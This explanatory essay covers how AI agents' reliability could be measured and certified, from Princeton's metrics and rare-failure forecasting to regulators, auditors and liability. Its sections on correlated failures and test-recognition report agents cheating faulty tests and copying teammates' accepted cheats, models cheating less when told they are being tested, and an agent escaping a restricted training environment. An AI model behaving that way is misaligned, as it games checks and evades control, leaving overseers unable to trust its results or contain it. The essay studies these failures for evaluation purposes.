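Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tried to measure how reliable AI agents are, separately from how capable they are. An agent is a model that takes actions, such as searching the web or changing a booking. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents did 165 research tasks from a benchmark called GAIA and the 26 airline tasks without known errors. The researchers ran each task five times, reworded the instructions in five ways, changed the format of the data, and made the agents' tools fail at random.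 They measured reliability with twelve metrics in four groups.

| Group | What the metrics measure | Main findings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take the same actions in the same order, and cost about the same | Outcomes varied in all models; agents chose similar actions but varied their order |
| Robustness | How well accuracy holds up after tool failures, format changes and rewording | Most models coped with tool failures and format changes; rewording still hurt many |
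| Predictability | Whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, and whether it is higher for successes than for failures | The match improved in recent models; the ability to tell successes from failures improved only on airline tasks |
| Safety | How often an agent breaks a rule, and how much harm that could do | Recent models broke fewer rules; on airline tasks, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

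The measure of consistent outcomes shows why accuracy isn't enough. If an agent succeeds at a task in a fraction *p* of its runs, its score for that task is (2*p* − 1)², and its overall score is the average over all tasks. An agent that always solves 60% of the tasks and never solves the rest scores 1, while an agent that solves every task 60% of the time scores 0.04. Both are 60% accurate, but the first is much easier to approve for limited use because its owner can avoid giving it the tasks it fails.

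Over the two years of releases, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only a little, and barely at all on the research tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a problem. The researchers left safety out of the overall reliability score because an average could hide the failures of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

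Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate attention because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, though they accept that a model that is always right is also always consistent. Their evidence is fairly narrow. Twenty-six airline tasks is a small sample, another language model judged the rule-breaking, and developers have released stronger models since. They suggest that companies require minimum scores before letting an agent work unsupervised, with stricter requirements for agents that act more independently.

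### A hundred steps in a row

Small error rates matter more for agents because a long task has many steps. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, and one failure ruins the task, the chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To complete 99% of such tasks, the agent would need to succeed at 99.99% of its steps.

This arithmetic is too pessimistic if the agent can notice and repair its mistakes. The table assumes that the agent makes a mistake in 1% of steps and corrects some share of those mistakes.

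| Share of mistakes the agent corrects | Chance of completing 100 steps |
| --- | --- |
| None | 37% |
| Half | 61% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 99% |

Correcting 90% of its mistakes improves an agent's reliability as much as making 90% fewer. Rabanser and colleagues found that most models recovered well when a tool failed or returned an error. Tool errors are easy to detect, but an agent gets no error message when it misreads its instructions. An agent also can't undo some mistakes, such as sending money to the wrong account.

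The calculation also assumes that each step fails independently. If an agent instead misunderstands 1 task in 100 from the start and gets every step of it wrong, it still succeeds at 99% of steps, but it completes 99% of its tasks instead of 37%. A certifier should therefore measure success on whole tasks rather than calculate it from the success rate of single steps. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds that testers should examine everything the agent did, not only the final result, because its reliability depends on how it acts throughout the task. For example, an agent that reads another customer's file before booking the right flight has failed, even though the booking is correct.

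### Forecasting failures that a test is too small to show

Companies test models on hundreds or thousands of queries and then release them to answer billions a day. As with aircraft software, nobody can run enough ordinary tests to rule out very rare failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, proposed a way to estimate the risk of such failures from a small test.

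The method relies on the randomness in how a language model picks its words, which means the same query can get a safe answer many times and then a dangerous one. Testers can measure how likely a query is to produce a dangerous answer, even when it has produced only safe ones so far.

1. Collect a sample of the queries the model will receive in use, say 1,000.
2. For each query, estimate *p*, the chance of a bad answer. Testers can ask the query many times and count, or compute the probability of one particular bad answer directly from the model.
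3. Convert each *p* into a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, let *S* be the share of queries that score at least as high, so *S* is about 1/1,000 for the highest and 10/1,000 for the tenth. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record events such as floods, suggests that ln *S* will be close to a straight line at this end of the scale. Fit the line ln *S* = *aψ* + *b*.
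5. Among *n* queries in use, the riskiest should have an *S* of about 1/*n*. Its score is therefore *ψ* = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*, and converting back gives *p* = e^(−e^(−*ψ*)).

For example, suppose the riskiest of 1,000 queries has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a bad answer and the tenth riskiest has a 1 in 10,000 chance. If *p* is written as 10^(−*k*), the line through these two points reduces *k* by a quarter each time the number of queries grows tenfold, from 4 to 3 and then to 2.25.

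| Number of queries | Chance of a bad answer to the riskiest one |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 180 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 50 (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 18 (forecast) |

A tester who ran each of the 1,000 queries once would probably see no bad answers, but the forecast is that at least one of a million users will send a query that produces a bad answer about 5% of the time.

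A bad answer can be likely across many queries even if each query carries little risk. If *n* users each send one query, and query *i* has a chance *p*ᵢ of getting a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). For a million queries that each have a one-in-a-million chance, this is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their versions from before safety training. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them against 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The typical error across all the forecasts, averaged on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so some of the others must have been very far off. For a certifier, a forecast that is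 too low is more dangerous than one that is too high. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

### How far to trust the forecast

The forecast assumes that the line stays straight well beyond the data and that the test queries resemble those the model receives in deployment. Jones and colleagues checked it only for deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test, and did not study adversaries who change their queries in response to the model.

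Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on real user messages flagged as toxic, estimating the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They explain that if the test misses a rare type of query that is riskier than the rest, the line describes only the other queries, and no method of fitting the line can fix this. They propose training the model so that its risk on common queries better predicts its risk on rare ones. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60, but the improvement on the toxic messages was much smaller.

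Small samples can also show patterns that aren't real. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) measured how quickly extremely toxic outputs become rarer as toxicity increases, a property closely related to the slope of the line. Interfering with a model's inputs seemed to change this property a lot in a test with 2,000 prompts, but the change was about 30 times smaller with 30,000 prompts. The curve from the smaller test had passed a standard check of whether it fitted the data.

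Estimating *p* for each query is the step that takes the most computation. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five fairly small open models 313 harmful questions, 10,000 times each. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions on a single try, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 tries.

They also used importance sampling, as driving researchers do in simulators, to get these estimates from fewer samples. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, then corrected for the difference. With 500 samples, they could estimate a risk of around 1 in 10,000, a rate at which 500 ordinary samples would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answer.

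Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording could change the risk of a query by several orders of magnitude. A certifier who tests only one wording of each question could therefore get a very misleading result, and needs to sample the wordings that people actually use. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), which proposes another sampling method, describes this area of research as still at an early stage. For now, a high forecast gives a developer good reason to block a release, but a low one is weaker grounds for approving it, because the test may have left out the dangerous queries.

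### Failures that come together

An average failure rate does not show whether failures happen one at a time or all at once. Suppose a company runs a million copies of a model, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious failure on any day. If the failures are independent, about 100 copies fail every day, and the company can hire people to deal with them. If the copies instead share a fault that some event triggers once in 10,000 days, the failure rate is the same, but nothing goes wrong for about 27 years on average, and then all million copies fail together. Testing a million copies on one day gives only one trial of the shared fault.

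Using models from several companies helps less than it might seem. Kelly and colleagues found simple questions that models from different companies all failed. Separately written programs also often fail on the same inputs.

Adversaries make failures cluster too, because someone who finds a query that causes a failure can repeat and share it. *SCARCE* (2026) proposes estimating the failure rate for a given share of hostile users. For example, if a model fails once in a million ordinary queries and once in 1,000 hostile ones, its overall failure rate is about 2 in a million when 0.1% of queries are hostile and about 11 in a million when 1% are. This is more informative than a single rate, but the figure for hostile queries is out of date as soon as somebody discovers a better attack. Testers also can't get a rate by searching for attacks themselves, because, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language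 Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out, finding a failure does not reveal how probable it is.

Bad behavior can also spread from one agent to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one automatic test was faulty and rejected correct code. They could submit correct code anyway, report the faulty test, or cheat by writing code just to pass it, which their instructions forbade.

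In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams whose members could see each other's earlier work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who saw them still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

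Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw a cheat accepted. None of the agents in the large networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts. Warnings from honest agents greatly reduced cheating in some conditions. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

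A certifier who tested these agents one at a time would have reported a 7% cheating rate, which is a poor predictor of how they behave in a team. A reliability claim should therefore specify whether agents work alone, how many work together, and whether they can see each other's work.

### Models that recognize a test

A test can also mislead if the model behaves differently when it identifies the situation as a test. A language model may learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen deliberately programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests.

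cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses the safety report that Anthropic published for its Claude Mythos 5.2 model. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for signs that it was treating a situation as a test and letting this affect a choice. It found clear signs in 43% of the transcripts from its automated behavior tests, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic hardly estimated how much this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. Without that estimate, nobody outside the company can tell how far to discount the results.

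A small experiment suggests that a model may cheat far less often when it is told it is being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53% (Fable 5.1). The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. If they hold up, a certifier that allows cheating in up to 10% of test runs could approve a model that cheats in a third of its real work.

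Suppose a model passes 300 trials without a failure, and internal readings suggest that it treated 43% of them as tests. If the certifier counts only the other 171, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 1.8%. This correction is sensible but incomplete, because the readings may miss some trials that the model treated as tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that awareness of testing may be more common than the company believes.

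Testers could run every important test both with and without obvious signs that it is a test, as peralice did, and publish the difference in results. They could also rely more on records of real use, which the model has no reason to treat as a test. Jones and colleagues suggest applying their forecasts to a model already in service, partly because the queries are then real.

### Letting the model decline

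A model that is too unreliable to handle every case may still be reliable enough for some. The IDx-DR eye-screening software gave no result when it could not read a patient's photographs, and Doctronic's AI passed some renewal requests to a doctor. A language model could similarly decline any case where its confidence is below a cutoff. Raising the cutoff lowers both the error rate and the share of cases the model handles, called its coverage.

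Suppose a model would make 400 errors in 10,000 cases, and most of them are in cases where its confidence is low.

| Cases the model accepts | Errors in accepted cases | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 10,000 | 400 | 4% |
| The most confident 9,500 | 200 | 2.1% |
| The most confident 8,000 | 50 | 0.6% |
| The most confident 5,000 | 5 | 0.1% |

A model that would get 400 of 10,000 cases wrong can meet a 1% limit on errors in the cases it answers by declining 2,000 cases that include 350 of those 400. Somebody else must then handle the declined cases. If people find the same cases difficult, they will be slower and make more mistakes than usual. A threshold for such a model should also set a minimum share of cases that it must answer, since otherwise it could pass by declining almost everything.

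The numbers in the table are also only estimates. If a model makes five errors in 5,000 cases, testers can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 0.2%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, they would need 3,000 cases that the model accepts and handles without an error. At 50% coverage the model accepts half the cases, so they would have to test it on 6,000. Testers should choose the cutoff before they collect these cases, because a cutoff chosen to suit one set of cases will probably do worse on the next.

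A model can use its confidence to decide which cases to decline only if it is less confident in the answers it gets wrong than in those it gets right. This ability is called discrimination, and good calibration does not guarantee it. A model that is right 96% of the time and reports 96% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its success rate, but it is as confident in its failures as in its successes.

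Rabanser and colleagues measured calibration and discrimination by asking each agent, after a task, to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on the airline tasks, but not on the open-ended research tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Declining to answer when confidence is low is therefore a more promising safeguard for narrow, structured work than for a general assistant. It also gives no protection when an adversary finds a query that the model answers wrongly with high confidence.

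The agents in this study rated their confidence after finishing, when a wrong refund would already have gone out. To prevent the error, an agent has to judge its confidence before each step it cannot undo. It must also stop at a safe point, because an agent that cancels a customer's flight and then declines to book the new one leaves the customer worse off than if it had never started.

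## Who could certify a general-purpose model

If tests show that an agent rarely sends a wrong refund and stops when it is unsure, a company can reasonably let it issue refunds. Those tests don't show whether the underlying model should adjust insulin doses. Regulators approve an eye-screening program or an airliner for a stated use, but developers sell one language model for thousands of uses and replace it every few months.

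Suppose 1,000 of those uses could do serious harm, and a certifier wants to show a failure rate below 1% in each. By the rule of three, that takes 300 failure-free trials per use, or 300,000 for the model. Testing four new versions a year would take 1.2 million trials. A computer can run that many, but someone has to know the right answer to each. The certifier also has to know what the 1,000 uses are, and customers keep finding new ones.

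Certifying each application separately avoids this problem. A company that builds a chest X-ray program on a general model can test it on chest X-rays, and the FDA has cleared such a program. But if a thousand companies built on the same model, each would have to check whether it can be tricked into ignoring its instructions, and none could see how the developer trained it. This approach also wouldn't cover someone asking a general chatbot about chest pain.

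Certification could be split between the model and its applications. In aviation, an engine gets its own certificate, and the aircraft maker must still show that the engine works in that aircraft. A model certifier could test what matters in nearly every use, such as how often the model obeys instructions hidden in a web page, and leave the error rate for each job to whoever certifies the application. This seems the best arrangement, but the analogy is imperfect because an engine maker can list the temperatures and speeds within which its test results hold, while nobody knows how to write such a list for a language model.

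### The bodies that test models now

The developer knows most about its model and can refuse to supply it, as Anthropic did for fully autonomous weapons. It can also stop its own work. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a restricted training environment. But a developer's decision doesn't bind its competitors.

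The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the federal agency for measurement standards. It had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models, when it announced new testing agreements in May 2026, according to dig.watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. NIST says companies take part voluntarily. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes what appears to be the same center under a new name, still working through voluntary agreements.

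An executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026 gave no one the power to approve models. Alston Privacy's *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses* notes that the order expressly disclaims any authority to require licenses or preclearance. It does create a threshold of a kind, because the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency must develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Participating developers are then asked to give the government such a model up to 30 days before releasing it to selected partners.

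The White House finalized its framework for testing AI models in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Secrecy makes some sense for a test of hacking ability, but it prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the test. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The paper proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, do the assessments, since they don't depend on developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

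The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's science and technology department, also tests models before release by agreement with their developers. It is not a regulator, and it has said that it does not aim to declare any system safe through its evaluations.

Independent evaluators depend on developers for access. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state where they rested on redacted evidence. That is a decent compromise for a research report, but if METR issued a certificate on these terms, the public would have to trust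 its conclusions without seeing why it had reached them.

Anthropic has since promised more access. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several organizations, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessors. The evaluators would verify safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic could presumably end this arrangement too.

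| Body | What it can examine | Whether it can forbid a use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Everything about its own model | Yes, by contract or by not supplying the model |
| CAISI | Models that companies submit | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Models that companies submit | No |
| Independent evaluators | Whatever the developer agrees to show | No |
| European Commission's AI Office | Documents and models it demands under EU law | Not in advance, but the Commission can order a model restricted or withdrawn |

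American states have concentrated on disclosure. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law, SB 53, lets companies design their own safety practices and has government bodies verify the companies' claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends this approach as a way to gather evidence while the technology is changing too fast for fixed rules. A future certifier could use that evidence, but SB 53 does not make developers wait for approval.

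### Self-assessment in the European Union

The EU's AI Act comes closer to certification, but most of its detailed requirements apply to uses rather than models. It lists high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, grading exams and deciding who gets credit. It also covers AI that performs safety functions in products such as elevators and medical devices.

The Act requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness but does not specify a number. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, must test it against "probabilistic thresholds" set beforehand and state its accuracy in the instructions. The provider can choose those thresholds itself. One maker of hiring software might let its product mistakenly reject 5% of qualified applicants and another might allow 20%, and both could conclude that their software was appropriately accurate.

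For most of the listed uses, the provider also judges whether it has met the requirements. It prepares technical documentation, checks its system against the Act, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. National authorities can investigate afterwards and order a system off the market.

Some systems need an outside assessment by a notified body, usually a private company that a national government has authorized. This applies to remote facial recognition and other biometric systems if the provider has not fully followed official technical standards. It also applies to AI in products that already needed such an assessment, including many medical devices. Manufacturers generally choose the notified body and pay it.

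Under the Act, a company that builds hiring software on someone else's general model counts as the provider of that software and has to assess it. It must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", unless it planned for the change in the original assessment. This makes sense when the company makes the change itself, but if the model's developer replaces the model, the company may find out only when applicants start getting different results. The Act also requires model developers to give documentation to companies that build on their models, which helps but doesn't replace running the tests again.

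General-purpose models have separate rules. Developers must document their models, and developers of the most powerful ones must also evaluate and reduce "systemic risks". The AI Office can run its own evaluations. The rules don't require developers to get permission before releasing a model.

Companies do not yet have to follow the rules for high-risk systems. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The main reason was that the technical standards were late. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them by April 2025. In October 2025 the bodies adopted emergency measures to speed up the work, aiming to finish the main standards by the end of 2026.

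Once the Commission has officially recognized a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. The standards probably won't set the missing numerical thresholds, however. A single standard for exam grading and border checks can hardly set an error rate for both, so it is more likely to describe how to choose a measure and test against it.

### Licensed private verifiers

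Some researchers would rather have governments license private companies to do the certifying. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets". A government would set the results it wanted, such as a maximum rate of some kind of accident, and license private regulators that could show their methods achieved those results. Each developer would have to hire one of these regulators.

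Advocates of private verifiers argue that governments lack the expertise to write technical rules for AI and take too long to change them. A private verifier can match AI companies' salaries and revise its tests when a new model comes out. Competition would reward verifiers that found cheaper ways to reach the same result.

California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have had the state's attorney general designate private organizations to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have been voluntary, but in the bill's early form it gave developers a defense against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The legislature did not pass the bill that year.

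Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and colleagues proposed four "AI assurance levels" for audits in January 2026. At the lowest level, auditors work for a limited time with limited access and trust much of what the company tells them. At the highest, they check continuously and can detect deliberate deception. Without such levels, two companies can both truthfully claim to have passed an independent audit, even if one auditor read a report and the other spent months inside the company. A regulator could accept a low level for a homework helper and require a high one for a system that controls a power grid.

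One objection is that a verifier paid by developers will be lenient. Developers who can choose their verifier have an incentive to pick a lenient one, so a strict verifier will lose business until it relaxes its standards.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are paid greatly affects how truthfully they report. Factories there chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited polluted less.

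A government could copy all of this for AI. Developers would pay into a fund, and the government would assign the verifiers. Repeating the measurements would be difficult, though. A second inspector can measure the same chimney again, but a model's failures may be so rare that there is little to measure.

Judging verifiers by results alone would also be a slow way to identify a bad one. Suppose each product approved by a lax verifier has a 2% chance of a grave failure in a year, compared with 0.5% for a strict one, and each verifier has approved 20 products. The lax verifier would still have a 67% chance of seeing no grave failures in the first year. The government would do better to test the verifiers directly, by giving each one a model with planted faults and counting how many it finds.

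A licensed verifier would at least not work for the company whose product it was judging, unlike the Boeing employees who make findings for the FAA. It would still need the developer's cooperation, so a license would have to include a legal right to see the model and the records of the model's failures.

### OpenAI's proposed capability limit

In November 2026, two of the leading developers began arguing over a number that could be used to decide what they were allowed to build. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had written in September that companies' voluntary safety commitments should become mandatory and be enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies (Pachocki (2026), *An Alien Mind*). On November 22, he proposed a measure for comparing developers' models (Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*).

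Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of one) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it assigned probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* tokens that actually came next, its loss is −(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*, and its perplexity is e raised to that loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

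Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, that none will cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a stated milestone. They would then agree on the next limit. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a November 30 statement by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, backs the idea. As Constantin points out, they did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

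Perplexity is attractive because using it doesn't require anyone to guess what a new model will be able to do. Pachocki argues that most surprising new abilities come from better prediction. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a prediction of further "transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about 2. Pachocki does not know what those abilities will be.

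OpenAI's models are approaching such levels faster than before. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. At the new rate, a model would pass through Pachocki's window in about seven weeks instead of 11 months, which would leave very little time to negotiate a limit once models reached it.

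On December 4, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's figures and a reply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

The measure does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for good results. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

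Kaplan also thinks developers could easily cheat by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z gives it a probability of zero. Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a single Z in the test text makes the perplexity infinite, so the model would pass any limit while remaining extremely useful. An auditor would spot this trick but might miss a subtler one.

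Kaplan still worries that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. He would also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

Perplexity per token is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100, the one that divides it into 100 tokens averages 1.0 per token and the one that divides it into 125 averages 0.8. Dividing the total loss by the number of letters instead fixes this, provided everyone uses the same text. OpenAI measured its models on its own private code, but Larsen and colleagues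 think an outside body could fairly easily assemble a shared test.

They support a perplexity limit despite its faults, because they think that a slowdown is urgent and that companies could improve the standard over time. They would want a reasonable third party to judge compliance. They also warn that researchers would keep finding better training methods under the limit, so a company that broke it could catch up very quickly.

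OpenAI's limit would stop developers from building a model because it might be too capable to control, not because it fails too often. As a model improves, it gets closer to being allowed to read X-rays alone, but also closer to OpenAI's limit.

Reliability is part of the condition for raising the limit, because a monitoring system can fail too. A real milestone would need a maximum share of dangerous actions that the monitor may miss and a rule about who runs the test.

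The dispute is still a useful warning for anyone choosing a test for granting permission. Perplexity worked well as a research measure partly because no researcher gained by making it look worse, but developers do gain from that once a limit depends on it. GPT-4.5 and o3 also show that a measure can track progress well over several years and still rank two models in the wrong order, which matters because a certifier has to decide about individual models. Someone other than the developer should therefore test the finished system's reliability in the job it will do.

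### Making someone pay for a wrong certificate

A certifier will be more careful if it loses money when it is wrong. Courts can make it pay after a mistake, and insurers can charge it for the risk in advance.

The PIP breast implant case shows how slowly courts can work. A French company filled implants with cheap industrial silicone and sold them to women around the world until 2010. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified the company's quality system. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to inspect the devices or make surprise visits, although they had to act on signs of a problem. In 2021, more than a decade after French authorities took the implants off the market, a Paris appeals court found that TÜV had been negligent.

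The early version of SB 813 would have weakened this incentive for developers. Protection from lawsuits gives developers a reason to seek a certificate, but if the certificate is wrong, an injured person may get nothing from the developer. A fairer arrangement would make the verifiers who sell this protection liable for careless work.

The EU is increasing makers' liability. From December 9, 2026, member states must apply a revised product liability law to new products, including software. Someone injured by defective software does not have to prove that the maker was careless. The law covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses, so a patient hurt by a faulty diagnostic program could sue under it, but a job applicant rejected by mistake could not.

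Insurers can reward good testing before anyone is hurt. An agent might handle a million refunds a year, with each mistake costing $50. If it has passed 300 trials without an error, its error rate could still be as high as 1%, and the insurer could face $500,000 in claims. After 3,000 trials without an error, potential claims fall to $50,000. The insurer can then offer a lower premium, and the company can decide whether the saving justifies the extra tests.

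Insurers have supported this kind of work before. In the 1890s American fire insurers paid for the testing of electrical equipment, because they had to pay when bad wiring burned down a building, and the laboratory they supported became Underwriters Laboratories. A startup called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company now combines a standard for AI agents with audits and insurance. Other insurers have been more wary, and in late 2025 several large ones asked American regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies. A refusal to insure can indicate that a system is risky, but it may only mean that the insurer has no data.

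Liability and insurance are much less effective against catastrophes. If a company worth $5 billion has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, the expected harm is $100 million a year. But the company can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is only $5 million a year, and it has far too little reason to prevent the disaster. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, but no insurer could cover the whole loss, and payouts cannot compensate people who have died. For failures on that scale, someone needs the authority to refuse permission beforehand.
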